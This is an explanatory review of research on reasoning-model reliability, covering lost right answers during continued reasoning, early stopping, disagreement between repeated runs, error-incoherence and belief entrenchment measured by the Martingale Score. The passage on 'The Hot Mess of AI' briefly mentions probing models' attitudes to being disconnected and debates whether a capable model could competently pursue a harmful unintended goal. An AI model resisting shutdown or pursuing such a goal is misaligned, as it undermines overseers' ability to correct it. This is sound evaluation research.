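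*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* applies this formula to six small reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers capped chains at 4,096 tokens and forced an answer every 512 tokens. The table shows how accuracy among unfinished chains changed between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Total change | From changed answers | From selection |
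|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

All six models gained more right answers than they lost. Five of them had falling curves because chains with right answers tended to finish early. The totals in the third column are sums over four intervals, each with fewer chains than the one before, so no single group of chains improved by 20 points. When the researchers followed fixed groups of chains over the whole range, accuracy stayed flat or rose.

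They also ran the smallest model with a cap of 16,384 tokens. From 4,096 tokens onwards, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 28.6 points. Changed answers contributed +7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from −4.4 to +21.8, so it isn't clear whether reasoning for that long still helped.

Sorting finished chains by length can mislead in a similar way, because harder problems produce longer chains. The longest group would have the lowest accuracy even if every extra token helped. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 960 chains on AIME problems into five groups by length and found that accuracy fell from each group to the next longer one. They took this as confirmation that the extra computation was largely unproductive, but problem difficulty could also explain the drop.

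### How often continuing loses a right answer

The gains in the table are net figures, so they could hide many individual losses. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* measured these losses directly. It took every chain from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that gave a correct forced answer by 2,048 tokens and went back to the first point where the forced answer was correct, regardless of how the chain ended. It then ran four new continuations from each of these 379 points.

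The forced answer was correct at all 379 points, so any continuation that ended in a wrong answer lost a correct one. Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 points. At least one lost it at the other 31, including three points where all four did.

The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At 12 of the 379 points, the original chain had gone on to reach a wrong answer. New continuations from those 12 points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% from the other points. In a separate test with eight chains for each of 367 problems, ten problems accounted for 40% of the losses. The average loss of 3.6 percentage points is therefore a poor guide to any one question. On most questions, continuing rarely loses the right answer, but on a few it does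 so about half the time.

Temporary losses were more common than lasting ones. On the 367 harder problems, 40 of the original chains switched from a right forced answer to a wrong one at some point, but only 13 of the chains that had ever been right before the end finished wrong.

The 3.6 points aren't the net effect of reasoning, because the experiment leaves out cases where the current answer was wrong and continuing could only help. The cap is another limitation, because many chains were still running at 4,096 tokens, where the researchers had to force the "final" answer too. Raising the cap to 16,384 tokens reduced the share of chains that hit it from 44% to 11%. With the higher cap, 3.3% of chains lost an early right answer, compared with 2.5% when the same chains were cut off at 4,096 tokens, so the lower cap didn't hide a large loss.

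### A planted wrong answer

The researchers also tried to make the model abandon right answers. At 90 of the 379 points, they added a sentence to the chain, written as if the model had found an error and concluded that "the correct answer should be W". At 60 of these points, W was a wrong answer the model had given to the same problem in another run. At the other 30, W was the right answer plus one.

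When forced to answer immediately afterwards, the model was right in only 32.2% of cases and answered W in 64.4%. When it continued reasoning instead, it ended with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% without the planted sentence, and with W only 5.0% of the time.

At that point in the chain, current-answer accuracy was 32% and final-answer accuracy was 94%. A stated confidence of 90% would have been about right for the final answer but far too high for the current one. The model was probably completing a text that had just given W as the answer, but someone who read only the forced answer would have concluded that the model had changed its mind. Some of the flips that other researchers find with forced answers may also reflect the last sentence of the chain more than the reasoning as a whole.

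*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related kind of recovery. Models sometimes gave the right final answer after researchers corrupted their reasoning. This happened even when the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted chain, and it was especially common in larger models. The models were therefore not simply ignoring the chain and solving the problem again.

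The planted sentence was a mild test, however, because it came without an argument. A wrong answer supported by a plausible derivation might be much harder for a model to correct, and a model that switches from a right answer to a wrong one while reasoning usually produces such a derivation.

### The most that early stopping could gain

If continuing rarely loses a correct answer, stopping early can't raise accuracy much. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tests this with a hypothetical stopping rule that has access to the correct answers and ends each chain at the first checkpoint where the forced answer is correct. On held-out chains, the rule raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model (two of 110 chains) and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model (two of 80). No practical rule using the same checkpoints could achieve higher accuracy. The hypothetical rule would also have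 saved 39% of the tokens.

The practical stopping rules the researchers tried did worse than letting the model finish. For the smaller model, they tested 44 versions of existing methods and their own, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping as soon as two forced answers in a row agreed cut the average length from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but also cut accuracy from 77.3% to 65.5%.

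Caldarella and colleagues found a larger possible gain, about 10 points on their image questions, but their practical rule achieved none of it. The rule stopped a chain once the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines, which halved the length of the chains and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that the share of lost answers rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, which can't be right if both figures cover the same chains. Correct final answers and lost answers would then add up to 82.7% under the rule, but only 76.6% of the full chains ever had the right answer.

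An alternative is to train the model to keep right answers. Lee and colleagues looked for places where a model writes down an answer partway through its reasoning, then rewarded the stretches of reasoning that led to right answers and penalised those that led to wrong ones. Adding this to the stronger of two standard training methods raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems from 58.1% to 59.5%. But accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5% on AIME 2025, where they say models are most prone to losing right answers. Adding it to the weaker method raised AIME 2025 accuracy by 1.8 points, so it is hard to say whether the training works for the reason they give.

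### Why the estimates differ, and what is unknown about larger models

The losses can be compared as a share of the chains that had the right answer at some point. In the test with eight chains per problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave a wrong final answer in about 5% of the chains that had been right by 2,048 tokens. In Caldarella and colleagues' experiments, the figure was about 13% for image questions and 28% for Qwen3 on GPQA.

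How often researchers check the model's answer explains part of the difference. On a set of 240 chains, checking every 256 tokens instead of every 512 raised losses from five to seven, because it caught two chains that had been right only briefly. Checking after every line should catch many more. The type of question also matters, because a brief right answer is more likely to be luck when there are four options than when the answer can be any number. A model can also misread an image in ways that have no equivalent in a written mathematics problem.

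Counting unfinished chains as wrong can also make losses look larger. In an earlier test, *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* continued the 12 chains that had lost their answers and counted any continuation that hit the token limit as wrong. Only 16% of the continuations succeeded. A repeat of the test used a tighter limit but forced an answer whenever a continuation reached it, and 50% succeeded, so many of the apparent losses were chains that hadn't finished.

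A forced answer can change without the model changing its conclusion. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), an audit of stopping methods, describes chains that alternate between right and wrong forced answers. In about 40% of the switches examined, the answer written in the chain stayed the same. Random variation in forced answers didn't explain all the switching. The excess over random variation was largest for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, at 3.56%. So reversals also occur in a larger model and outside mathematics, but this figure doesn't show how many right answers were permanently lost.

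It is hard to guess whether larger models lose more right answers or fewer. They recover better from corrupted reasoning, which suggests they lose fewer. But Claude Opus 4, which is far larger than any model in the MATH-500 experiments, lost easy answers when a question contained distractions.

Running new continuations from right answers in a large open model would help to settle this. The problems would have to be harder than those in MATH-500, because such a model would get nearly all of those right, but the model would still have to solve some of them early. When the researchers tried AIME problems on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 12 of 120 chains had a right answer early enough to count. None of the 12 lost it, but with so few chains the true rate of loss could still be as high as 25%.

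## Disagreement between repeated runs on the same question

A model can reach an answer early in its chain of thought, keep it to the end and state 95% confidence, then give a different answer with the same confidence when someone asks the question again. The model draws each token at random from a range of likely ones. An early draw may decide which method it tries, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. A single run contains only one such choice, so it can look settled even when another run would reach a different answer.

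Suppose ten runs on a mathematics problem each state 95% confidence, but six answer 17 and four answer 23. At most one of these answers is right, so at most six of the runs are right, and the stated confidence is at least 35 points above their accuracy. Across a set of questions, accuracy can't exceed the average share of runs that give the most common answer, so a model whose average stated confidence is higher than that share is overconfident. This test doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it can't rule out overconfidence, because runs that agree may share a mistake.

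Current models still often succeed on one run of a task and fail on another. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested 12 models on 396 tasks that require tools, using five harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), and ran each combination of model, task and harness three times. The average success rate was 49.2%, but only 32.9% of combinations succeeded in all three runs. Another 32.6% had both successes and failures. These mixed results always split two to one, so two runs picked at random from the same combination would have different outcomes about 22% of the time.

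In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated data to decide whether investment returns were predictable. Two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The older Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. On data with a weak pattern, its three runs all agreed on only 3 of 20 samples, fewer than the five expected if each run had flipped a coin.

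### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a question into a part that repeats from run to run and a part that varies:

Error = Bias² + Variance

In the version based on the Brier score, each run gives a probability for every option. Bias² is the squared distance between the average of these probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Variance is the average squared distance between single runs and their own average. The share of error due to variance is called error-incoherence:

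Error-incoherence = (variance summed over questions) / (error summed over questions)

The main results in the paper use a logarithmic measure of distance instead, but the researchers report the same pattern with squares.

If every run names one option, variance in the squared version is the chance that two runs disagree, and error is twice the chance that one run is wrong. The table applies this to two invented models that each answer a two-option question 100 times.

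| Model | Wrong runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 90 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Nearly perfect | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 99% |

For the stubborn model, the error is 2 × 0.9 = 1.80 and the chance that two runs disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The nearly perfect model has one-ninetieth of that error, and almost all of its error is variance. Someone who got a wrong answer from the nearly perfect model and asked again would nearly always get the right one.

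A model can remove variance between runs by stating its doubt. If it picks one of two options by coin flip, its error is 1.0, half of it variance. If it answers "50% each" in every run, it has the same average answer but an error of 0.5, all of it bias. Hägele and colleagues asked Claude and the OpenAI models for a probability for each option so that the models could express doubt in this way.

### Naturally long runs and larger budgets

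The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. In one example, chosen for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every run. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the prompt's wording rather than chance.

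Error-incoherence was higher on questions that models reasoned about for longer on average, and on software repairs that took more actions. Models were also less accurate on those questions, so the questions were probably harder.

The researchers then split the runs on each question at their median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Two long runs were therefore probably more likely to disagree than two short ones.

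When the researchers raised the effort setting for the OpenAI models, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly. Raising Sonnet 4's thinking budget from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens improved accuracy but did not lower error-incoherence.

These results are compatible. As in Gema and colleagues' experiments, a run may be long because the model was already having trouble with the question. The budget experiment is therefore better evidence of what extra reasoning does, and it suggests a small gain in consistency.

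Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help by giving models room to backtrack. As a sign of backtracking, they counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" relative to the length of its reasoning. This frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA and rose with error-incoherence on MMLU, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

Averaging several runs reduces variance much more reliably. The researchers collected 320 runs of o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the invented example, averaging ten runs would cut the nearly perfect model's error by 89% and the stubborn model's by 9%.

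### What critics dispute

Critics object that difficulty could explain the link between length and error-incoherence, because hard questions cause both long reasoning and varied answers. Comparing runs on the same question partly addresses this, but one critic argues that the question itself could still produce the link. On many questions, a short plausible argument might support only one or two of the options, while longer arguments could support any of them. Answers from long runs would then vary more, whichever model was used.

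This alternative fits the data, so the experiment doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model inconsistent. A run that is long for its question is still a warning sign and a reason to try again, whatever made it long.

Another objection is that error-incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. A model can have an error-incoherence of 99% and still hardly ever fail. This matters because Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Critics reply that a very capable model could have a tiny error, nearly all of it from variance, and still pursue a harmful goal competently.

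Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the measure is meant to describe what failures look like, not how often they happen. He accepted that a tiny error could be nearly all variance but argued that this would be good news, since any unintended goal would probably differ from run to run. He also conceded that model size has a complicated relationship with error-incoherence. In Hägele and colleagues' experiments, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest ones.

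The critics' point about size matters more for judging stated confidence. A user needs to know how often two runs disagree, which is the variance itself and can't be worked out from the share alone. The user can measure that disagreement by asking the question again, but can't measure bias without knowing the right answers.

### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Del and colleagues tested how much disagreement helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. They ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 17 tasks, from competition mathematics to law. They took the majority answer and scored it by

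½ × agreement + ½ × average stated confidence of the runs that gave that answer

Suppose two runs both answer 17, with 90% and 80% confidence. Agreement is 1 and average confidence is 0.85, so the score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.85 = 0.925. If the second run answers 23 instead, agreement is 0.5 and the tie is broken at random. If 17 wins, its score is ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70.

The table shows AUROC, averaged over models and tasks.

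| Field | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs | Both, 8 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Two runs with both signals did better than eight runs with either signal alone in every field and on 14 of the 17 individual tasks. On the other three tasks (AIME, GPQA and law), eight runs with one signal did slightly better.

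Agreement between runs and stated confidence complement each other partly because, with only two runs, most pairs of answers tie on agreement, and stated confidence can break the tie. With more runs, the two signals rank answers more similarly, so each adds less to the other. When they are combined, the exact weights make little difference as long as both signals are included.

A score of 0.925 does not mean a 92.5% chance of being right, and the scores in each column are based on slightly different answers. Voting over eight runs corrects many mistakes that appear in only a few runs. The remaining wrong answers are the ones most runs share, so agreement between runs can't be used to detect them. The eight-run figures may therefore understate the benefit of the extra runs.

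With the same total number of tokens, agreement between runs of gpt-oss-20b was a much weaker signal at high reasoning effort than at low effort, while stated confidence remained a good signal. One reason is that each high-effort run uses more tokens, so fewer runs fit in the same total.

Running the models a second time was also more useful than having them reread their own chains of thought and rate their answers. On mathematics, rereading gave an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.84 for two runs and both signals.

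### Rewriting the end of a chain

A researcher can also repeat only the last part of a run. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens, had the model write a new ending, and checked whether the original answer reappeared. They tested five open reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of science-olympiad questions, and measured how often the original answer reappeared on problems that a model got right in some runs and wrong in others.

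Right answers reappeared more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For gpt-oss-120b, 66% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones reappeared on the science questions. On AIME 2025, the figures were 96% and 62%, so most wrong answers reappeared too. The gap was smallest for a 9-billion-parameter model on the science questions, at 45% and 38%.

gpt-oss-20b was more likely to repeat a wrong answer when more of its reasoning chain was kept. When the researchers cut its AIME chains after 25% of their tokens, 17% of wrong answers reappeared, compared with 43% after 75%. For right answers, the share rose from 73% to 88%.

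Iwase and colleagues also tested how well different signals separate correct from incorrect runs on the same problem. Stated confidence did little better than chance, with an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.61. Reappearance scored between 0.54 and 0.80 and was the best signal in 15 of the 20 combinations. Del and colleagues got higher figures for stated confidence, partly because they compared answers to different questions, where a model can raise its AUROC by being less confident on hard questions. Stated confidence may therefore help a user identify questions the model is more likely to get wrong, but it is a poor way to choose between runs that disagree.

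The researchers weight votes by whether an answer reappears. In the version they call cubic, an answer gets a weight of 1 if it appears in both endings of a chain and 1/8 if it appears in only one.

Suppose 30% of a model's partial chains always lead to the right answer, 17. The other 70% lead to 23 half the time and to various other answers otherwise. A plain vote picks 23, by 35% to 30%. Under the cubic rule, 17 gets a weight of 30 for every 100 chains. The answer 23 appears on average in both endings of 17.5 chains and in one ending of 35 chains, each counting for 1/8, so its weight is 17.5 + 35/8, or about 21.9, and 17 wins. The rule can favour an answer that some chains reach consistently over one that more chains reach only some of the time. If the consistent 30% led to a wrong answer, the rule would pick that answer.

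Iwase and colleagues prove a result for questions with only two possible answers. Let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers reappear. With enough chains, the weighted vote picks the right answer if

share of original answers that are right > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

If right answers reappear 80% of the time and wrong answers 40%, the weighted vote picks the right answer when more than one-third of the original answers are right, whereas a plain vote needs more than half. If 40 of 100 original answers are right, 32 of them reappear and 36 of the 60 wrong answers change to the right one, so 68 of the new endings are right. The weighted vote wins only because the new endings are more accurate than the originals. In the experiments, new endings were right about as often as the originals, and if the two are equally accurate, the threshold returns to one-half. The method can therefore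 make a right answer win from a minority of the original answers mainly when there are three or more candidate answers.

The main benefit of weighted voting is that it needs fewer tokens. Iwase and colleagues measured how many tokens each method needs to achieve 99% of the improvement that plain voting can eventually make over a single run. Plain voting needed a median of 4.6 times as many tokens as weighted voting, and up to 21 times as many. The difference is largest over the last few per cent of that improvement, where plain voting gains accuracy very slowly. For gpt-oss-120b on the science questions, weighted voting used about half as many tokens as plain voting to achieve 90% of the improvement and about a twentieth as many to achieve 99%. The gains in accuracy can be small. With five million tokens per problem, weighted voting raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on the science questions from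 53.7% to 54.5%.

Weighted voting also used more compute than plain voting in some cases, such as with a 30-billion-parameter model that already got 90% of AIME problems right in a single run. Weighted voting requires a visible reasoning chain that can be cut and continued, so people who use models with hidden reasoning have to repeat the whole run instead.

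## Testing whether belief changes can be predicted in advance

Repeated runs show how much a model's answer depends on chance, but not whether reasoning tends to push a belief in a direction predictable from where it started. An ideal reasoner's beliefs would have no such tendency, which is called the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turns this property into a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers, and reports that language models usually fail it.

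They test for a failure called belief entrenchment, in which reasoning systematically pushes a belief further in the direction it already leaned. On average, an entrenched forecaster who starts at 70% ends up above 70%, and one who starts at 30% ends up below 30%.

### The Martingale Score

The test fits a straight line to the changes in belief over many yes-or-no questions:

Δb = M × b + c + ε

Here b is the probability of "yes" before reasoning, Δb is the change during reasoning, c is a constant and ε is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The slope, M, is the Martingale Score:

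M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean of Δb)(bᵢ − mean of b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean of b)²

Four invented questions are enough to compute one.

| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The mean starting belief is 0.50 and the mean change is zero. The numerator is 0.030 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.030 = 0.07 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M is 0.35. If one belief starts 10 points higher than another, its predicted change is 3.5 points higher. Checking only the average change would miss this pattern, because the rises and falls cancel out.

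An ideal reasoner would score zero, apart from sampling error. A negative score means that high beliefs tend to fall relative to low ones, as they would if a model overreacted and then backtracked.

However, a score of zero doesn't prove that a model has the martingale property. If all four beliefs had risen by 10 points, anyone could have predicted the direction, but the slope would be zero. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) explain in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* that under the martingale property, a change in belief must be uncorrelated with everything the reasoner already knew. Anything the reasoner knew can therefore be used for a separate test, but the Martingale Score uses only the current belief. Augenblick and Rabin's own test looks for movement towards or away from 50%, but it would miss a reasoner who always went from 50% to 75%.

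### Whose beliefs the score measures

The models in the experiment wrote out their reasoning in steps, and a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the text and assigned a probability to each step. He and colleagues chose this method because the probabilities that models state and their token probabilities are often badly calibrated, and because users form their impressions from the text. The models never stated a probability themselves, so the results don't directly concern stated confidence.

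It isn't clear that the readings measure the beliefs of the model doing the reasoning. The instructions tell the judge, GPT-4o, to give its own probability that the answer is "yes", as an independent observer. The starting figure comes from a blank step before the reasoning begins, so it is the judge's first impression of the question, and the later readings track how far the text persuades the judge. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out that a prior belief may affect both the writing of the reasoning and the drawing of a conclusion from it. With a judge, these two stages are done by different models.

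The judge also sees all the steps before it fills in any probabilities, which could produce a positive score by itself. Suppose an ideal reasoner starts at 50% on every question and ends at 90% on half of them and 10% on the rest. Having seen the endings, the judge may write 55% at the start of the first group and 45% at the start of the second. Higher starting figures would then go with rises and lower ones with falls, even though the reasoner made no error. The judge is instructed to use only the current and earlier steps, but a model may not be able to ignore what it has read.

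He et al. compared GPT-4o's readings with those of other judges. The correlation was 0.75 to 0.78 with three other language models, and 0.88 and 0.72 with two people, who each rated 20 problems or fewer. This is good evidence that different readers interpret the text similarly, but it doesn't rule out a bias they all share, such as one that comes from knowing how the reasoning ends.

### Scores in forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

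The model answered three kinds of questions. The first were forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket about whether future events would happen. The second were questions of value from posts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their views. For the third, the model acted as a conference official and decided whether to accept a research paper, given its abstract and reviews.

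He et al. tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself that argued the opposite side. In different versions of the instructions, the researchers told the model to consider that it might be wrong, told it to argue only for its existing belief, or gave no such guidance.

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, and 48 of those were significantly positive. The table shows the average score across the six models and three sets of instructions, calculated from the published results.

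| Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Event forecasts | +0.037 | −0.010 |
| r/ChangeMyView | +0.102 | +0.072 |
| Paper acceptance | +0.057 | +0.143 |

These scores look small because they are per step. If the slope stayed the same for ten steps, two forecasts that started 10 points apart would end about 14 points apart on average, since 1.037¹⁰ is about 1.44. On the r/ChangeMyView questions, they would end about 26 points apart. A turn in a debate may contain more argument than a step of ordinary reasoning, so the two columns are not strictly comparable.

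The paper gives a higher average, 0.086, for step-by-step reasoning about paper acceptance, which matches the average obtained by ignoring minus signs. The signs matter because all three negative scores came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, an instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. This may have happened because the judge's first impression differed from the model's. A one-sided argument for the model's view would then move the judge away from its own starting point, making the score negative.

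The instruction to think critically made little difference overall. Debate reduced entrenchment in the pooled analysis, but not for paper acceptance, as the table shows. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the six, was clearly less entrenched than the others. *DERELAB* (2026) reports a similar result from a test in which models had to revise a conclusion after being given an exception. Confirmation bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, and several models recognised that a new fact weakened a conclusion but still said it followed. Switching on extended thinking suppressed the bias in Qwen3-32B. This evidence is limited, but it gives no reason to assume that models trained to reason at length are more entrenched than other models.

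To check that the score measures something harmful, He and colleagues compared it with the Brier score across set-ups, each covering more than 100 questions. Larger Martingale Scores were associated with worse forecasts. A forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. For step-by-step reasoning about events, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better (lower) than this, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a worse one.

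They describe this link as causal, but they never varied entrenchment on its own. For example, an instruction to argue only one side could both raise the Martingale Score and make the forecast less accurate. The researchers adjusted for the instructions and other differences between set-ups, which partly addresses this problem. But the comparison ignores the score's sign, so it treats overreaction the same as entrenchment. They also acknowledge finding no such link for paper acceptance.

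### When a predictable change is a correction

A positive Martingale Score may reflect a faulty first belief instead of faulty reasoning. Suppose a model's quick forecasts are too cautious, so that events it gives a 70% chance happen 85% of the time and events it gives a 30% chance happen 15% of the time. If reasoning moves these forecasts to 85% and 15%, the changes are correct, but they are also entirely predictable from the first forecasts. The changes differ by 0.30 between the two groups and the first forecasts differ by 0.40, so the Martingale Score is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This is far higher than any score in the experiment, yet the Brier score improves from 0.150 to 0.128.

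Now suppose the quick forecasts were already calibrated, so the events happen 70% and 30% of the time. The same changes would still score 0.75, but the Brier score would worsen from 0.210 to 0.233. Only the outcomes distinguish the two cases, so without an answer key, as on r/ChangeMyView, a positive score can't show whether reasoning made the beliefs better or worse.

He et al. do have outcomes for the forecasts, and they report that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. They measured this by the distance between the probability and the outcome, which scores extreme forecasts too favorably. In the second example, the average distance falls from 0.42 to 0.36 even though the forecasts get worse. It would have been better to compare Brier scores before and after reasoning.

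Mistaken assumptions can also make a belief move predictably. He et al. cite Molavi (2021), *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, for the claim that the martingale property is the defining mark of Bayesian rationality. But Molavi (2025), *Misspecified Bayesianism*, finds that many rules for changing beliefs that look non-Bayesian are indistinguishable from Bayesian updating with wrong assumptions. With such assumptions, a Bayesian's beliefs about a yes-or-no question can follow almost any pattern. For example, a forecaster who wrongly thinks that supportive arguments are rare will give each one too much weight. The forecaster will grow too confident because of that assumption, even while following the evidence and applying Bayes's rule perfectly.

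Nor does a low score prove good reasoning, since a model that never changes its figures scores zero.

### Noise in the first reading

Even an ideal reasoner can get a score other than zero if the judge misreads its beliefs. When the judge reads a starting belief as 5 points too high, the starting figure rises by 5 points and the measured change falls by 5. Random errors of this kind make high beliefs appear to fall and low ones appear to rise. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, work out the effect on an ideal reasoner's score:

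expected M = −σ² / (V + σ²)

V is the variance of the true starting beliefs and σ² is the variance of the reading errors. If the true beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points and the reading errors have one of 5 points, the score is −0.0025 / 0.0425, or about −0.06. That is as large in magnitude as many of the scores in the experiment, but negative.

Independent errors therefore can't explain the positive scores, and the real slopes may be steeper than the measured ones. These errors also make it harder to compare models. If one model's writing is harder for the judge to interpret, that model will appear less entrenched even if it isn't.

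Akke and colleagues remove the effect by using an earlier reading:

corrected M = Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

Here bₜ is the reading at step t, Δbₜ is the change from t to t + 1, and Cov is the covariance. The errors at steps t and t + 1 are unrelated to the error at t − 1, so they cancel out on average. In a simulation of an ideal reasoner with noisy readings, the ordinary score was −0.035 and the corrected score was +0.002, indistinguishable from zero. The correction would work less well if one judge wrote all the readings together, because their errors would probably be related to each other.

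They then applied it to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose chemistry and biology experiments over ten rounds and saw the results after each round. A judge used each model's reasoning to estimate how likely the model thought each ingredient or setting was to belong to the best combination. The corrected scores were negative at every step, so the models appeared to overreact to new results. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones.

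This is compatible with the finding of entrenchment, because in one experiment the models had only their own arguments to go on, while in the other they received new data every round. The same model could become more convinced of a view when reasoning alone and abandon it too quickly when given new data. But the starting figures may again explain the apparent overreaction. The judged beliefs were badly overconfident, with an ECE of almost 0.3, and overconfident beliefs should move back towards the middle when data arrive. Akke and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the overconfidence came from the models and how much from the judge.

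People also change their minds too much by a related measure. Augenblick and Rabin measured uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is a forecaster's probability, and compared the fall in uncertainty with the squared changes in p. The two should be equal on average. In forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events by more than three thousand people, the squared changes were 20% too large.

A fairer test of stated confidence would not use the judge. Researchers could ask the model for the probability of a fixed claim twice, in separate runs without reasoning, and once more after a long chain of thought. One early probability would serve as the starting belief, and the other would correct for noise. If the claims had known outcomes, the researchers could also tell whether the early or late probabilities were less accurate.

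### A model that reads its own answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, also avoid using a judge. They ask a model to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one continuous list, such as B, B, D, B, so each answer depends on the question and all the previous answers. Because there are only four or five options, the researchers can read each option's probability directly from the model's token probabilities.

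If Aₙ is the nth answer, the belief after n answers is

θₙ = P(next answer | A₁, …, Aₙ, question)

and the martingale property requires that E[θₙ₊ₖ | A₁, …, Aₙ] = θₙ for every later position k. If a model gives B a 60% chance at the start, B should also make up 60% of the tenth answers over many lists.

Individual lists of beliefs can still end at different values. For example, an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The chance of red is 50% at every draw when averaged over many such urns, but one urn may settle at 80% red and another at 30%. The martingale property guarantees that the beliefs in each list eventually settle, and Kim and colleagues treat the average of these final beliefs as the model's real belief.

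An earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, developed tests of the martingale property for models that learn from examples in a prompt, and found violations on simple artificial tasks. Kim and colleagues find that the violations on ordinary questions are mostly temporary. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a common-sense question repeatedly, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. The researchers note that level averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it, because opposite drifts in different lists of answers could cancel out.

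Two remedies reduced the drift, and combining them reduced it most. The first is to collect a few answers in separate, ordinary runs and put them in the prompt as "seed answers" before the list begins. The second is to train the model so that its predictions for early positions in the list match its predictions for later ones. This training treats the later predictions as fixed targets and never uses the correct answers.

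The table shows what happened to Llama's accuracy and calibration on questions testing common sense (CommonsenseQA) and general knowledge (TinyMMLU).

| Method | Common sense: accuracy | ECE | General knowledge: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 78.0% | 0.107 | 61.2% | 0.246 |
| List, no seeds | 50.0% | 0.127 | 46.0% | 0.176 |
| List, five seeds | 78.0% | 0.197 | 61.2% | 0.128 |
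| Trained, five seeds | 77.0% | 0.067 | 62.2% | 0.157 |

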